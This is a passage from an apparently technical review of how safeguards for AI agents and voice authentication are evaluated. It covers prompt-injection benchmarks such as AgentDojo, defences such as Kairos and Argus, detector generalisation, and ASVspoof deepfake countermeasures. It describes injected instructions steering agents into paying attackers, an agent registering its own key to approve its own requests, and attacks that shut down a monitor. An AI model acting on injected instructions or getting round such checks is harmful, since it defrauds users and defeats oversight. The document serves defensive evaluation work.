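In a second test, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, checking the sender's identity did not help against injected instructions. These instructions ran within the real user's session, so the agent's calls carried the real user's identity. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker by using a list of known payees. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

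Signed messages can stop a visitor who writes from her own account, but not an instruction hidden in an invoice. With a voice assistant, if the owner's phone signs whatever its microphone picks up, a visitor's request or a cloned voice will arrive with the owner's valid signature. The phone would have to identify the speaker before it signs, or ask for a fingerprint.

### Enrolment, recovery and broad permissions

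The main objection to relying on signatures is that they prove only that somebody used a key. Attackers can try to obtain a key or exploit permissions its owner has already given.

The first opportunity for an attack is enrolment, when the owner registers her first key. Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU's design with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. The proof that an executed action had the owner's approval assumes that only the owner can register her first key. When they removed that assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent registers its own key and approves its own requests. ASU guards against this by requiring a one-time token that reaches the owner by another route. AP2 treats issuing user credentials as out of scope.

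People also lose their phones, and then the bank has to decide who should receive a new key. Neither ASU nor aiAuthZ addresses stolen keys, since ASU's threat model excludes a compromised phone and aiAuthZ assumes that keys stay secret. Suppose the bank checks callers to its recovery line by voice, using the tandem from the t-DCF worked example, which let through 3% of fakes. Then 3% of faked calls would give the attacker a working key, and every payment signed with it would look valid.

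Broad permissions are a weakness even when the right person holds the credential. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that an access token's contents are fixed when it is issued and cannot adapt to new circumstances. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that the conditions under which somebody approved an action can change before it is completed, as when a contact's details change while a message is waiting to be sent.

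ASU lets users tick "allow similar" on a card, and the effect depends on how carefully the user reads. For a simulated approver who read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference, the option reduced the success rate of attempts to extend a permission from 20% to zero. For a careless approver who sometimes approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also approved later uses.

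Narrower permissions are safer, but somebody has to write them. South and colleagues suggest that a user could state a rule in plain language, such as access to one project's folders but not its financial ones. A language model would translate the rule into a formal policy for the user to review. They leave tests of the translations' reliability to future work.

Supporters can reply that these weak points are easier to defend than a voice check on every request. Enrolment and recovery are rare, so a bank can use precautions that would be too slow and expensive for every bill payment, such as a visit to a branch, a waiting period or a warning to the customer's old phone. Limits also reduce what an attacker can gain from a permission. The open mandate for the shoes can cost the buyer at most $200 if the companies checking it prevent reuse.

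The reply is convincing for everyday payments but less so for recovery. An attacker who fools the recovery desk can sign any number of requests until somebody revokes the key, whereas fooling a voice check once gets one request through. The same cloned voice may well work again, though.

### What a tester can measure

Binding and single use need a different kind of test from a voice check. The tester alters or repeats an approved request, and if even one such request executes, the system has a fault. A count of successful attacks is much less informative. Kodathala and colleagues ran up to 20 trials of each attack against each design, and no successes in 20 trials would by itself be consistent with a true success rate as high as 14%. The better evidence for ASU is the proof and the fact that the gateway executes its stored copy. But the proof covers a model of the protocol, so testers should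 focus on where the software might differ from that model.

Other parts of the system do have error rates:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked | Run harmless tasks | 0 of 97 for ASU, with simulated approvers |
| Interruptions | Count the approval requests | 0.75 per task for ASU |
| False descriptions accepted | Show approvers known attacks | 2% on the trusted card, for 15 language models |
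| Impostors who obtain a key | Stage enrolment and recovery attempts | Not measured for ASU or aiAuthZ |

A test that checks only an agent's behaviour can miss permissions that nobody abused. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover both what the agent did and what unauthorised effects remain possible. An agent might pay every bill correctly in a test while still being able to send £500 to a stranger. For payments, an evaluator could report the largest total the agent could send to the wrong people before its permission expires.

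The recovery desk can use the methods from speaker verification directly, because it has to give new keys to real customers and refuse impostors. In the earlier example, with one forged request in 1,000 and a cost of 10,000 for each forgery accepted, the evidence had to favour a genuine request by more than ten to one. Impostors would probably be more common among people asking for new keys. If they made up one caller in 100, the evidence would have to favour a genuine customer by about 100 to one, and by more if a stolen key could release more than one forged payment.

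## The case for testing the whole agent under attack

A voice check, an injection filter and a signed approval can each pass their own tests while the agent still sends money to a stranger. Agent security researchers therefore usually test the agent as a whole. They give it ordinary tasks, repeat them with hostile instructions planted in the material it reads, and check what it does. They report the attack success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes and, in some papers, the share of harmless runs that the defence wrongly blocks.

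### How AgentDojo builds a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of this kind. It simulates an office suite, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. The agent uses tools to read and change the records in each simulation, such as emails, bookings or payments. The test can insert an attacker's instructions into certain fields in these records, such as the text of an email or a bill.

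Each test case combines a user task with an attacker's goal. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. The test puts the attacker's text where the agent will find it while doing the user's task. Pairing every task with every goal in the same application gives 629 cases:

| Application | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
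|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Chat service | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Some researchers now use a larger set, such as the 949 pairs in *Bounded Agents* (2026).

After each run, ordinary code inspects the record, with one function checking whether the agent completed the user's task and another checking whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. But the code can miss partial harm. If the attacker wants the agent to book an expensive hotel and send out the user's personal details, an agent that only books the hotel counts as having resisted the attack.

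Besides the attack success rate, AgentDojo has two measures of usefulness:

- benign completion: the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks
- completion under attack: the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects

Wrongly blocked requests are not counted separately. They lower benign completion, but so do the agent's own mistakes, so an evaluator has to compare the agent's benign completion with and without the defence. The attack success rate can also be low because the agent is too incompetent to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request.

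### Recent results

In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran the 629 cases with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Their system, also called Kairos, holds back any action it cannot trace to a trusted source. The agent keeps working with a provisional copy of its files, and a second language model decides, before the action becomes irreversible, whether to release it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Benign completion | Completion under attack |
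|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Classifier that looks for injections | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent (a model writes rules for each task) | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL (the agent follows a program written in advance) | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

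CaMeL has by far the lowest attack success rate, but it completes less than half as many benign tasks as the undefended agent. An agent that did nothing would have an even lower attack success rate. *CT0* (2026) reports the same kind of contrast between two guards on a smaller set. They let through similar numbers of attacks, 4 and 2 out of 64, but the agent completed only 13 of 32 benign tasks with the first guard and 22 with the second. It completed 23 with no guard.

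Newer agents often resist AgentDojo's usual attacks without an added defence. *GRAD* (2026) reports one success in 70 attacks on an undefended DeepSeek Flash agent. Shavit's *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports no successes in 20 attacks in a pilot with GPT-5.2, so he did not test his defence on that agent. These tests are small, but they suggest that the usual attacks can no longer be used to rank defences for some current agents.

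People find attacks that a fixed test does not contain. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. The organisers have repeated the competition several times since, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

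### Testing agents on a real computer

AgentDojo's agents act only through simulated tools, whereas many working agents run commands on a real computer. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such agents and a defence called Argus. Argus works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file, start a program or contact another computer. Argus compares these requests with the user's task. If one doesn't fit, it stops the process responsible and lets the agent try another way to finish the task.

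The test has 126 attack scenarios of nine kinds and 43 benign scenarios. Each successful attack leaves a distinctive trace, such as a particular file or network connection, and the test checks for that trace without relying on Argus's own alerts. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

They report four measures, shown here beside the attack success rate without Argus:

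| Agent | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Defence success | Benign runs with an alert | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 72.1% | 4.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 63.1% | 27.9% | 97.6% |

Defence success is 100% minus attack success, so there are only three distinct measures. It also counts attacks the agent would have resisted on its own as successes for Argus. Opus 4.7 reaches 100% defence success with Argus, but it resisted 91.9% of the attacks without Argus.

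GPT-5.1's improvement is slightly overstated because the 97.3% excludes 15 scenarios in which the attacker tries to shut down the monitor, while the 38.9% includes them. Over the same 111 scenarios, attack success with Argus would be 44.1%, still less than half the original rate.

Argus raised an alert in 12 of GLM-5.2's 43 benign runs, but those tasks were not necessarily lost, because an agent can often recover when Argus stops one process. The completion figures come from the attacked runs, so they don't show how many of the 12 tasks the agent finished. An operator would want that number, because a brief interruption is much less disruptive than a refused request.

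### Counting the harm itself

The best argument for testing the whole agent is that the test measures the harm itself. If an agent follows instructions in a letter and pays a stranger, that counts as a successful attack, whatever the identity checks found. A tandem metric that covered only the speaker verifier and the countermeasure would miss this loss.

A whole-agent test also works on any design. It doesn't need separate scores, or even separate checks, so it can compare an agent that has an injection-resistant model and no filter with one that has a vulnerable model and three filters. Unlike Shire and Kim's detector test, it covers what the agent does with an injection that gets past a filter.

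The agent's reaction to a block also matters. When Kairos blocks an action, it tells the agent to continue with the rest of the user's request, which helps explain why completion under attack rose from 59.8% to 69.5%. A test that only replays old logs cannot measure this reaction. Shavit replayed the logs of an older agent and assumed that a blocked action ended the attack or the task. He notes that this assumption overstates security, because a live agent might find another way to achieve the attacker's goal, and understates usefulness, because it might also find another way to help the user.

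### What a cost function would add

These measures leave open how many blocked requests it is worth accepting to prevent one attack. Suppose that defence A lets 2% of attacks through and blocks 10% of benign requests, while defence B lets 5% through and blocks 2%. Blocking a benign request costs 1. The expected cost per request is then

share of attacks × attack success rate × cost of a successful attack
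 + share of benign requests × share of them blocked

This is the same kind of calculation as the a-DCF, with only two classes of request. If attacks make up 0.1% of requests and a successful one costs 100, defence A costs 0.001 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.999 × 0.10, which is 0.102. The other results follow in the same way:

| Situation | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of requests are attacks, each success costs 100 | 0.102 | 0.025 |
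| 1% of requests are attacks, each success costs 1,000 | 0.299 | 0.520 |

B is better for the agent that faces few attacks and has little to lose, and A is better for the other agent. If 1% of requests are attacks, A becomes the better choice when the cost assigned to a successful attack rises above about 264.

Hempel and colleagues instead multiply benign completion by the share of attacks that fail. If the agent completes every benign request that the defence doesn't block, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.93. B would therefore score higher in both situations, because the formula doesn't account for how common or harmful attacks are.

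The same problem affects their comparison of real systems. Kairos scores 82.8 out of 100 and CaMeL 37.9. But if 1% of requests are attacks and each unfinished benign task costs 1, CaMeL has the lower expected cost when a successful attack costs more than about 1,900. Few people would choose CaMeL on those terms for an assistant that sorts email, though a company whose agent can make large transfers might.

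This calculation needs only the published rates, so researchers could add it to existing results with little work. Adding the visitor and the cloned voice would take new tests, because AgentDojo assumes that the user's request is genuine. Shavit's results show how much tests that make this assumption can miss. He joined AgentDojo runs into longer sessions in which either an injected instruction or another person took over partway through. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless actions, his audit caught 76% of the injected actions but only 5% of the other person's, no better than chance. The audit checks whether each action fits the current request, and the other person's actions fitted that person's own requests.

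Argus has a similar weakness, since it treats the user's request as the authority for what the agent may do. When Kashyap and colleagues put the attacker's instruction in the request itself, 14 of 15 attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded despite Argus. The other three agents let none through, mostly because they refused such instructions anyway.

### Success rates and the attacks behind them

One objection is that an attack success rate describes only the attacks that somebody tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate that depends on the population of attacks and the definition of success. Two rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately.

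Published attack success rates are often unsafe to compare because they are measured differently. Kashyap and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works at least once in five runs, while Hempel and colleagues run each case once. An attack that works 20% of the time would have a 67% chance of counting as a success in the first test and a 20% chance in the second. Tool names can also affect results. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that renaming tools changed attack success considerably on two other benchmarks, but only slightly on AgentDojo.

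Even one set of attacks can produce very different success rates. Participants in the competition could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. The rate per attempt is more relevant if an attacker gets a single try, and the rate per scenario if they can keep trying.

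The definition of success also affects how well the rate reflects harm. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and concealed it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted. A customer who learns at once that her money has gone may have a better chance of recovering it, but the agent has still sent it. On the other hand, participants could see the agent's whole conversation before they attacked, which few real attackers could do.

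The objection also applies to tandem metrics, because the share of fakes that a voice system accepts depends on which fakes are in the test. Thresholds chosen on one set of attacks worked badly for T05 on a more varied set. Readers can put their own priors into a cost function, but they can't use it to find the success rate of an attack that nobody has tried.

The expected cost can show how much an error in the attack success rate would matter. In the high-stakes situation, A stops being the better choice if its attack success rate rises above 4.2% while B's stays at 5%. Such a rise is plausible. Kairos let through 2.7% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but 8.8% in a test where a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, although that test also used a different, weaker model as the agent. If A's rate rose in the same proportion, from 2% to about 6.5%, and B's stayed the same, A's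 expected cost would be 0.75 and B's would be 0.52.

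## Whether measured error rates hold against new attacks

To estimate the losses to expect with a safeguard in place, an evaluator needs to know the share of fakes or injections that get past it, and can measure that share only on attacks that already exist. Speech researchers make the test more realistic by training a countermeasure on fakes from one set of speakers and synthesis methods, then testing it on other speakers and mostly on other methods. This estimates how well the countermeasure will do against attacks its developers have never seen.

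### Thresholds chosen in advance

When Kinnunen and colleagues set the countermeasure's threshold for the 2019 challenge data in advance, T05's cost on synthetic and converted speech was nearly nine times what an ideal threshold would have given. The verifier's errors contributed 0.0304 in both cases, while the countermeasure's contribution rose about 47-fold, from 0.0063 to 0.2956. The verifier's threshold held up far better in a separate comparison, where choosing it on development data instead of test data raised the verifier's contribution only from 0.0627 to 0.0860. The real speakers in the development and test data were evidently more alike than the old and new fake speech.

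The detection cost barely changed for simulated replay attacks. One simulation program with a few adjustable settings produced all of these attacks, whereas many research teams supplied the synthetic and converted speech. This result therefore shows that a threshold works when the attacks hardly change, but it is weak evidence about recordings that a criminal plays through a real loudspeaker.

### How ASVspoof 5 holds attacks back

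For the fifth challenge, Wang and colleagues used recordings of almost 2,000 speakers, compared with about 100 in earlier editions:

| Set | Speakers | Human recordings | Faked recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

No speaker or attack appears in more than one set, so a team that chooses its threshold on the development set practises on attacks missing from its training data.

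The contributors of the development and evaluation attacks tuned their synthesis systems against stand-in verifiers and countermeasures that the organisers had trained. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks are adversarial, meaning they add a filter designed to mislead the countermeasure, the verifier or both. The organisers also compressed some evaluation recordings, both human and fake, with methods such as MP3 and telephone codecs, which they did not apply to the training set.

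The evaluation attacks are unseen to different degrees, because about half are related to attacks in the development set. For example, one is a variant of a development system, and another is that same system with an adversarial filter.

Teams could enter a countermeasure alone (Track 1) or a complete system that also verifies the speaker (Track 2). In the closed condition, they could train only on specified data. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and pretrained speech models, as long as these did not overlap with the evaluation speakers or recordings.

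Outside data made a large difference. Team T45 (unrelated to the 2019 entry with that label) came first in both conditions of Track 2, with a minimum a-DCF of 0.2814 in the closed condition and 0.0756 in the open one. The organisers' verifier scored 0.6869 without a countermeasure. T45 used the same kind of verifier in both conditions, so the improvement probably came mainly from its countermeasures. In the open condition, these started from a model pretrained on a large amount of real speech.

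The high actual costs of leading entries in Track 1 have a different cause from T05's failure. T05's threshold came from its own scores on development data, and it failed when the attacks changed. T45, which also led the open condition of Track 1, accepted every fake there because its scores were on the wrong scale for the organisers' fixed threshold. When Wang and colleagues later converted those scores to log-odds with a one-line formula, the cost fell sharply. T45's actual cost is therefore not evidence that new attacks defeated its detector.

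An attack seems to be "new" to a detector when it is unlike the training data, regardless of its age. MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, was the hardest attack for closed-condition countermeasures to detect, while two of the easiest were recent voice-cloning systems. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest to detect.

### Results on other test sets

After the challenge, Wang and colleagues tested four of the five best open-condition countermeasures on 6,000 recordings from each of several collections. Half of the recordings were fake. One collection, In-the-Wild, contains real and fake speech of 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social networks and video sites.

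| Test set | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40% | 12.30% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.27% | 26.63% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone speech | 13.13% | 25.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.63% | 14.87% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.85% | 14.71% |

These detectors handled 16 attacks from 2024 but did badly on attacks up to nine years older. The older attacks are not especially hard to detect. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports an EER of 0.82% on the 2019 test set for AASIST, a very small detector trained on the 2019 data. On In-the-Wild, AASIST's EER is 43%. An operator would probably see higher error rates than those in the table, because each EER uses the best threshold for that collection.

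The WildSpoof challenge, whose results came out in December 2025, built this kind of change into its test. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) specified one training collection, SpoofCeleb, and the same costs and priors as ASVspoof 5. Teams could use pretrained models, but they had to score each test recording independently to prevent them from adapting a system to the test set. A parallel track invited other teams to build speech synthesisers from similarly noisy, everyday recordings, and nobody could enter both tracks.

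One entrant's countermeasure had an EER of only 0.16% on SpoofCeleb. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, report the a-DCF of their complete system beside those of two other teams:

| Team | SpoofCeleb | WildSpoof synthetic speech | ASVspoof 5 | ASV 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T01 | 0.0856 | 0.0870 | 0.0419 | 0.2320 |
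| T02 | 0.1611 | 0.1329 | 0.0269 | 0.2543 |
| T03 (Farhadipour and colleagues) | 0.0457 | 0.1924 | 0.4088 | 0.3252 |

T03 was the best of the three systems on SpoofCeleb, the familiar collection, and the worst on all the others. T02 was the worst on SpoofCeleb and the best on ASVspoof 5. A buyer who compared the systems on SpoofCeleb alone would therefore have chosen T03.

To find out what makes the difference, another WildSpoof team trained several countermeasures on SpoofCeleb and tested them on the ASVspoof 5 development set (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*). Some started from WavLM, a model pretrained on speech, and others from Dasheng, a model pretrained on general audio. In the versions marked "varied", the researchers randomly shifted the statistics of the network's internal features during training to imitate unfamiliar recording conditions and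 synthesisers.

| Countermeasure | EER on SpoofCeleb | EER on ASVspoof 5 development set |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 0.055% | 11.885% |
| WavLM, trained with distorted audio | 0.041% | 6.970% |
| Dasheng, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.050% | 3.122% |
| Dasheng, 0.6 billion parameters, varied | 0.078% | 1.777% |
| Dasheng, 1.2 billion parameters, varied | 0.154% | 1.193% |

All five detectors look nearly perfect on SpoofCeleb, and the one that did best on unfamiliar data comes last. The development set is easier than the evaluation set because it has no adversarial attacks or compressed recordings. But a tenfold difference between detectors trained on the same collection suggests that failure on new data is not inevitable.

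### The argument that detectors cannot generalise

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* that current detectors mostly memorise the traces of the synthesis systems in their training data. They say new kinds of synthesiser appear every month while retraining takes months or years, so attackers can always find one the detector wasn't trained on.

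One paper tested a verifier on cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, made by three free systems from 20 minutes of each person's speech. The verifier's threshold allowed one casual impostor in 10,000, which is also NIST's limit. It accepted 43.1% to 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. The paper's abstract refers to commercial speaker verification, but the verifier it describes is a standard research model trained on public data. The result shows how badly a verifier can need a countermeasure, but it doesn't measure the error rate of any bank's product.

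Their countermeasure had an EER of 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same three systems and 24.84% on clips from eight other synthesisers. The second test had only 157 real and 169 fake clips, so the true EER could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 32%, but the increase is too large to be due to chance. Background noise raised the EER on the familiar systems to 16.24%, and training with distorted audio reduced this to 2.55%.

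The argument's weak point is that this countermeasure was trained on fakes from only three systems, imitating 30 people. Unsurprisingly, it learned features specific to those systems. Showing that detectors in general cannot handle new attacks would require testing detectors with much broader training.

Speech DF Arena, a public leaderboard for deepfake detectors, provides such a test. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes current countermeasures as essentially the same as deepfake detectors. Dowerah and colleagues combine each detector's scores from 14 test sets and calculate one pooled EER, using a single threshold across all of them. In 2025 the best open-source system had a pooled EER of 15.68%. Nearly all the open-source systems had been trained only on ASVspoof 2019.

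In 2026 Lin, Wang and colleagues, in *Teffic-Audio*, reached 1.454%. Their detector has a fairly ordinary design, and they show how much each part of its training contributed:

| Training | Pooled EER | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Many collections of fakes, sampled at random | 7.159% | 19.650% |
| Equal numbers from each synthesis system | 6.456% | 17.840% |
| More real speech added | 5.435% | 13.630% |
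| Varied noise, compression and transmission faults added | 1.454% | 1.405% |

The last step produced most of the improvement without adding any new synthesis systems. Many recordings in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set are compressed, so compression may have caused much of the apparent failure against new attacks.

The headline figure may overstate how well this detector handles new attacks. Its training data listed about 150 synthesis systems, some probably counted twice, and ten of the 14 test sets come from collections whose training portions it had used. On the other four test sets, its EERs were still only between 0.25% and 2.04%. On In-the-Wild it scored 1.32%, where the leading ASVspoof 5 entries had scored between 6.85% and 14.71%. Its worst result was 7.03%, on a set from a 2022 Chinese challenge, even though its training data included part of that collection.

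Commercial detectors have improved as well. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an EER of 0.14% on the full Track 1 evaluation set for their company's detector, and between 0.38% and 0.79% for four competitors on ASVspoof 5 data. At the product's fixed threshold, their detector made 521 errors on 680,774 recordings. Its actual cost was 0.00644 and its minimum cost 0.00361, so fixing the threshold in advance added little. The best open-condition entry in 2024 had a minimum cost of 0.0750. However, ASVspoof 5 has been public for some time, so a good score on it is no longer strong evidence that a detector will catch unpublished attacks.

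Many detectors still fail on some recent test sets. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a collection of social-media deepfakes in 14 languages on which 11 academic detectors had EERs between 40% and 50%, little better than guessing. One design had an EER of 49.40% after training on ASVspoof 2019 and 27.65% after training on SpoofCeleb. The better training data reduced the error rate a lot, but it was still too high for any bank to use the detector on such recordings.

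Detectors can generalise to some extent. Training them on broader data with realistic distortion has cut error rates on unfamiliar collections several-fold, and some earlier failures had little to do with speech synthesis. But a detector's results on familiar data are still a poor guide to its results elsewhere, and nobody can be sure beforehand which future attacks will resemble the training data closely enough to be detected.

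Attackers also don't choose their methods at random. The Neural Defend detector missed 0.056% of all the fakes in ASVspoof 5, but 0.42% of those from YourTTS, a free voice-cloning system. A fraudster who used only YourTTS would get past the detector at about 7.5 times the overall rate. That is still a tiny rate, but the same ratio could matter a great deal with a weaker detector.

### The same problem in injection detectors

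People who protect agents often choose an injection detector by its score on a public benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) checked whether those scores predict how 15 detectors behave on the material agents actually read, such as calendar entries, transaction lists and confirmation messages.

AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the outputs, which were harmless because the data contained no attacks. He then planted an attack in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and labelled every changed output as injected. He did the same with τ-bench, a customer service simulation, where he hid the attacks in product names. This method avoids the doubtful labels that make authorisation hard to score, but it covers only injections.

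The third test set was BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted. For each detector and each test set, Liu used the threshold at which the detector wrongly blocked 1% of harmless inputs. Six of the detectors caught these shares of injections:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
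| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

The best detector on BIPIA is nearly useless on AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, the correlation between rankings on those two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28.

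Suppose that 0.1% of inputs are injections, the agent obeys every one that gets through, and each success does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly blocking an input. If one wrongly blocked input counts as 1, the expected harm per input without a detector is 1.0. PIGuard would reduce this to 0.059 if it performed as it did on BIPIA, but only to 0.989 if it performed as it did on AgentDojo.

PIGuard's training data explains much of this. It contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA intended for training. It contained none of the attacks in the other half, which Liu used for the test. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the test attacks, which were new by the usual standard but came from the same source as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

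Liu also tested the reverse case, in which a known attack appears in a new setting. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that he planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside a tool's output. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on an attack's wording did not improve detection in the new setting. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources he searched. It had trained on documents and tool outputs with other instructions planted in them.

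The detectors' tendency to block harmless outputs was much more stable. Ranking the detectors by the share of harmless outputs they blocked at their default thresholds gave a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 blocked 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and because a task involves several outputs, it would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

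Liu's detection figures are probably optimistic. He chose each threshold on the same harmless inputs he tested on, so his results are closer to speaker verification's minimum detection cost than to its actual detection cost. He also used attacks fixed in advance, and he expects an attacker who adapts to a particular detector to do better.

### Using the speech protocol for agents

ASVspoof's organisers separate the training and test sets by synthesis system, because new sentences from a synthesiser used in training would be too easy to detect. PIGuard's result on BIPIA shows the effect of separating a test for agents only by wording. A stricter test would hold back whole applications, document formats and groups of attack authors from training. Evaluators could then check whether a detector trained on emails also works on bank records.

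The separate development set is just as useful. Developers could choose a threshold on one set of unfamiliar attacks and fix it before the evaluator tests the detector on another set. The evaluator could then report both the actual and the minimum detection cost, to show whether a failure came from the threshold or the detector.

Liu had enough information to audit the training data of only two of the 15 detectors. Having closed and open conditions would help with this problem. A closed condition shows which design learns best from the same examples. An open condition is closer to what an operator can buy, but its results are hard to interpret unless developers disclose their training data.

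No protocol can measure a safeguard's error rate against next year's attacks. But an operator can use its own customers and documents to measure how often the safeguard refuses genuine requests, then work out how many attacks it could accept before it stopped being worth using. In the worked example for the t-DCF, the countermeasure rejected 3% of human speech and accepted 5% of fakes. If attacks made up 5% of attempts, it would lower the expected cost as long as it accepted fewer than about 91% of fakes. If they made up 1%, the limit would be about 52%. The countermeasure would still be worth having after a collapse in performance like the one Hong and colleagues measured.

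Other decisions have less room for error. If the countermeasure accepted 25% of fakes instead of 5%, the number that also got past the verifier would rise from 150 to 750 per 100,000 attempts. A bank that had set its limit for voice-approved payments using the lower figure would lose five times as much to fraud as it had planned for.

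## Whether the two checks fail independently

The estimate of 150 accepted fakes per 100,000 attempts is the product of three rates. Fakes make up 5% of attempts, the countermeasure accepts 5% of those, and the verifier accepts 60% of fakes. But the 60% is the verifier's rate for all fakes, and it receives only those the countermeasure accepted. If those are unusually good fakes, the verifier may accept more than 60% of them.

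### What the t-DCF assumes

For any two checks, the share of attacks that pass both is

share that pass the first × share of those that also pass the second

The t-DCF replaces the second factor with the share of all attacks that would pass the second check on its own. This is correct if the two decisions are conditionally independent, meaning independent within each class of trial. Among spoofs, for example, the verifier must be equally likely to accept an attempt whether or not the countermeasure accepted it. The two scores can still be related across all attempts, and they usually are, because owners tend to do well on both checks.

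In 2020 Kinnunen and colleagues conceded that the assumption that the two checks fail independently "may seem somewhat questionable", but gave five reasons for making it. The verifier and the countermeasure do different jobs, and their developers train them on different speakers. The verifier compares each sample with a particular enrolled voice, while the countermeasure applies one model to every sample. Different teams may build the two systems, with different methods and data. The systems also typically use different acoustic features and classifiers.

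These are good reasons to expect the detectors to have different weaknesses, but the recording can still affect both. A crackling phone line may lower both of the owner's scores, and a very good clone may raise both of the attacker's. Kinnunen and colleagues accept that running both detectors on the same audio will create some dependence, but they assume independence anyway, mainly because it lets one party measure the verifier's error rates while another measures the countermeasure's, even on different recordings. Without that assumption, ASVspoof could not have accepted countermeasures from teams that had never built a verifier. Kinnunen and colleagues advise anyone who has both sets of scores to check how much the dependence matters.

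The case for independence is weaker in some newer designs. In Kurnaz and colleagues' jointly trained system, the countermeasure also receives the verifier's embedding of the test sample, so the two scores depend partly on the same evidence.

### How much the assumption can matter

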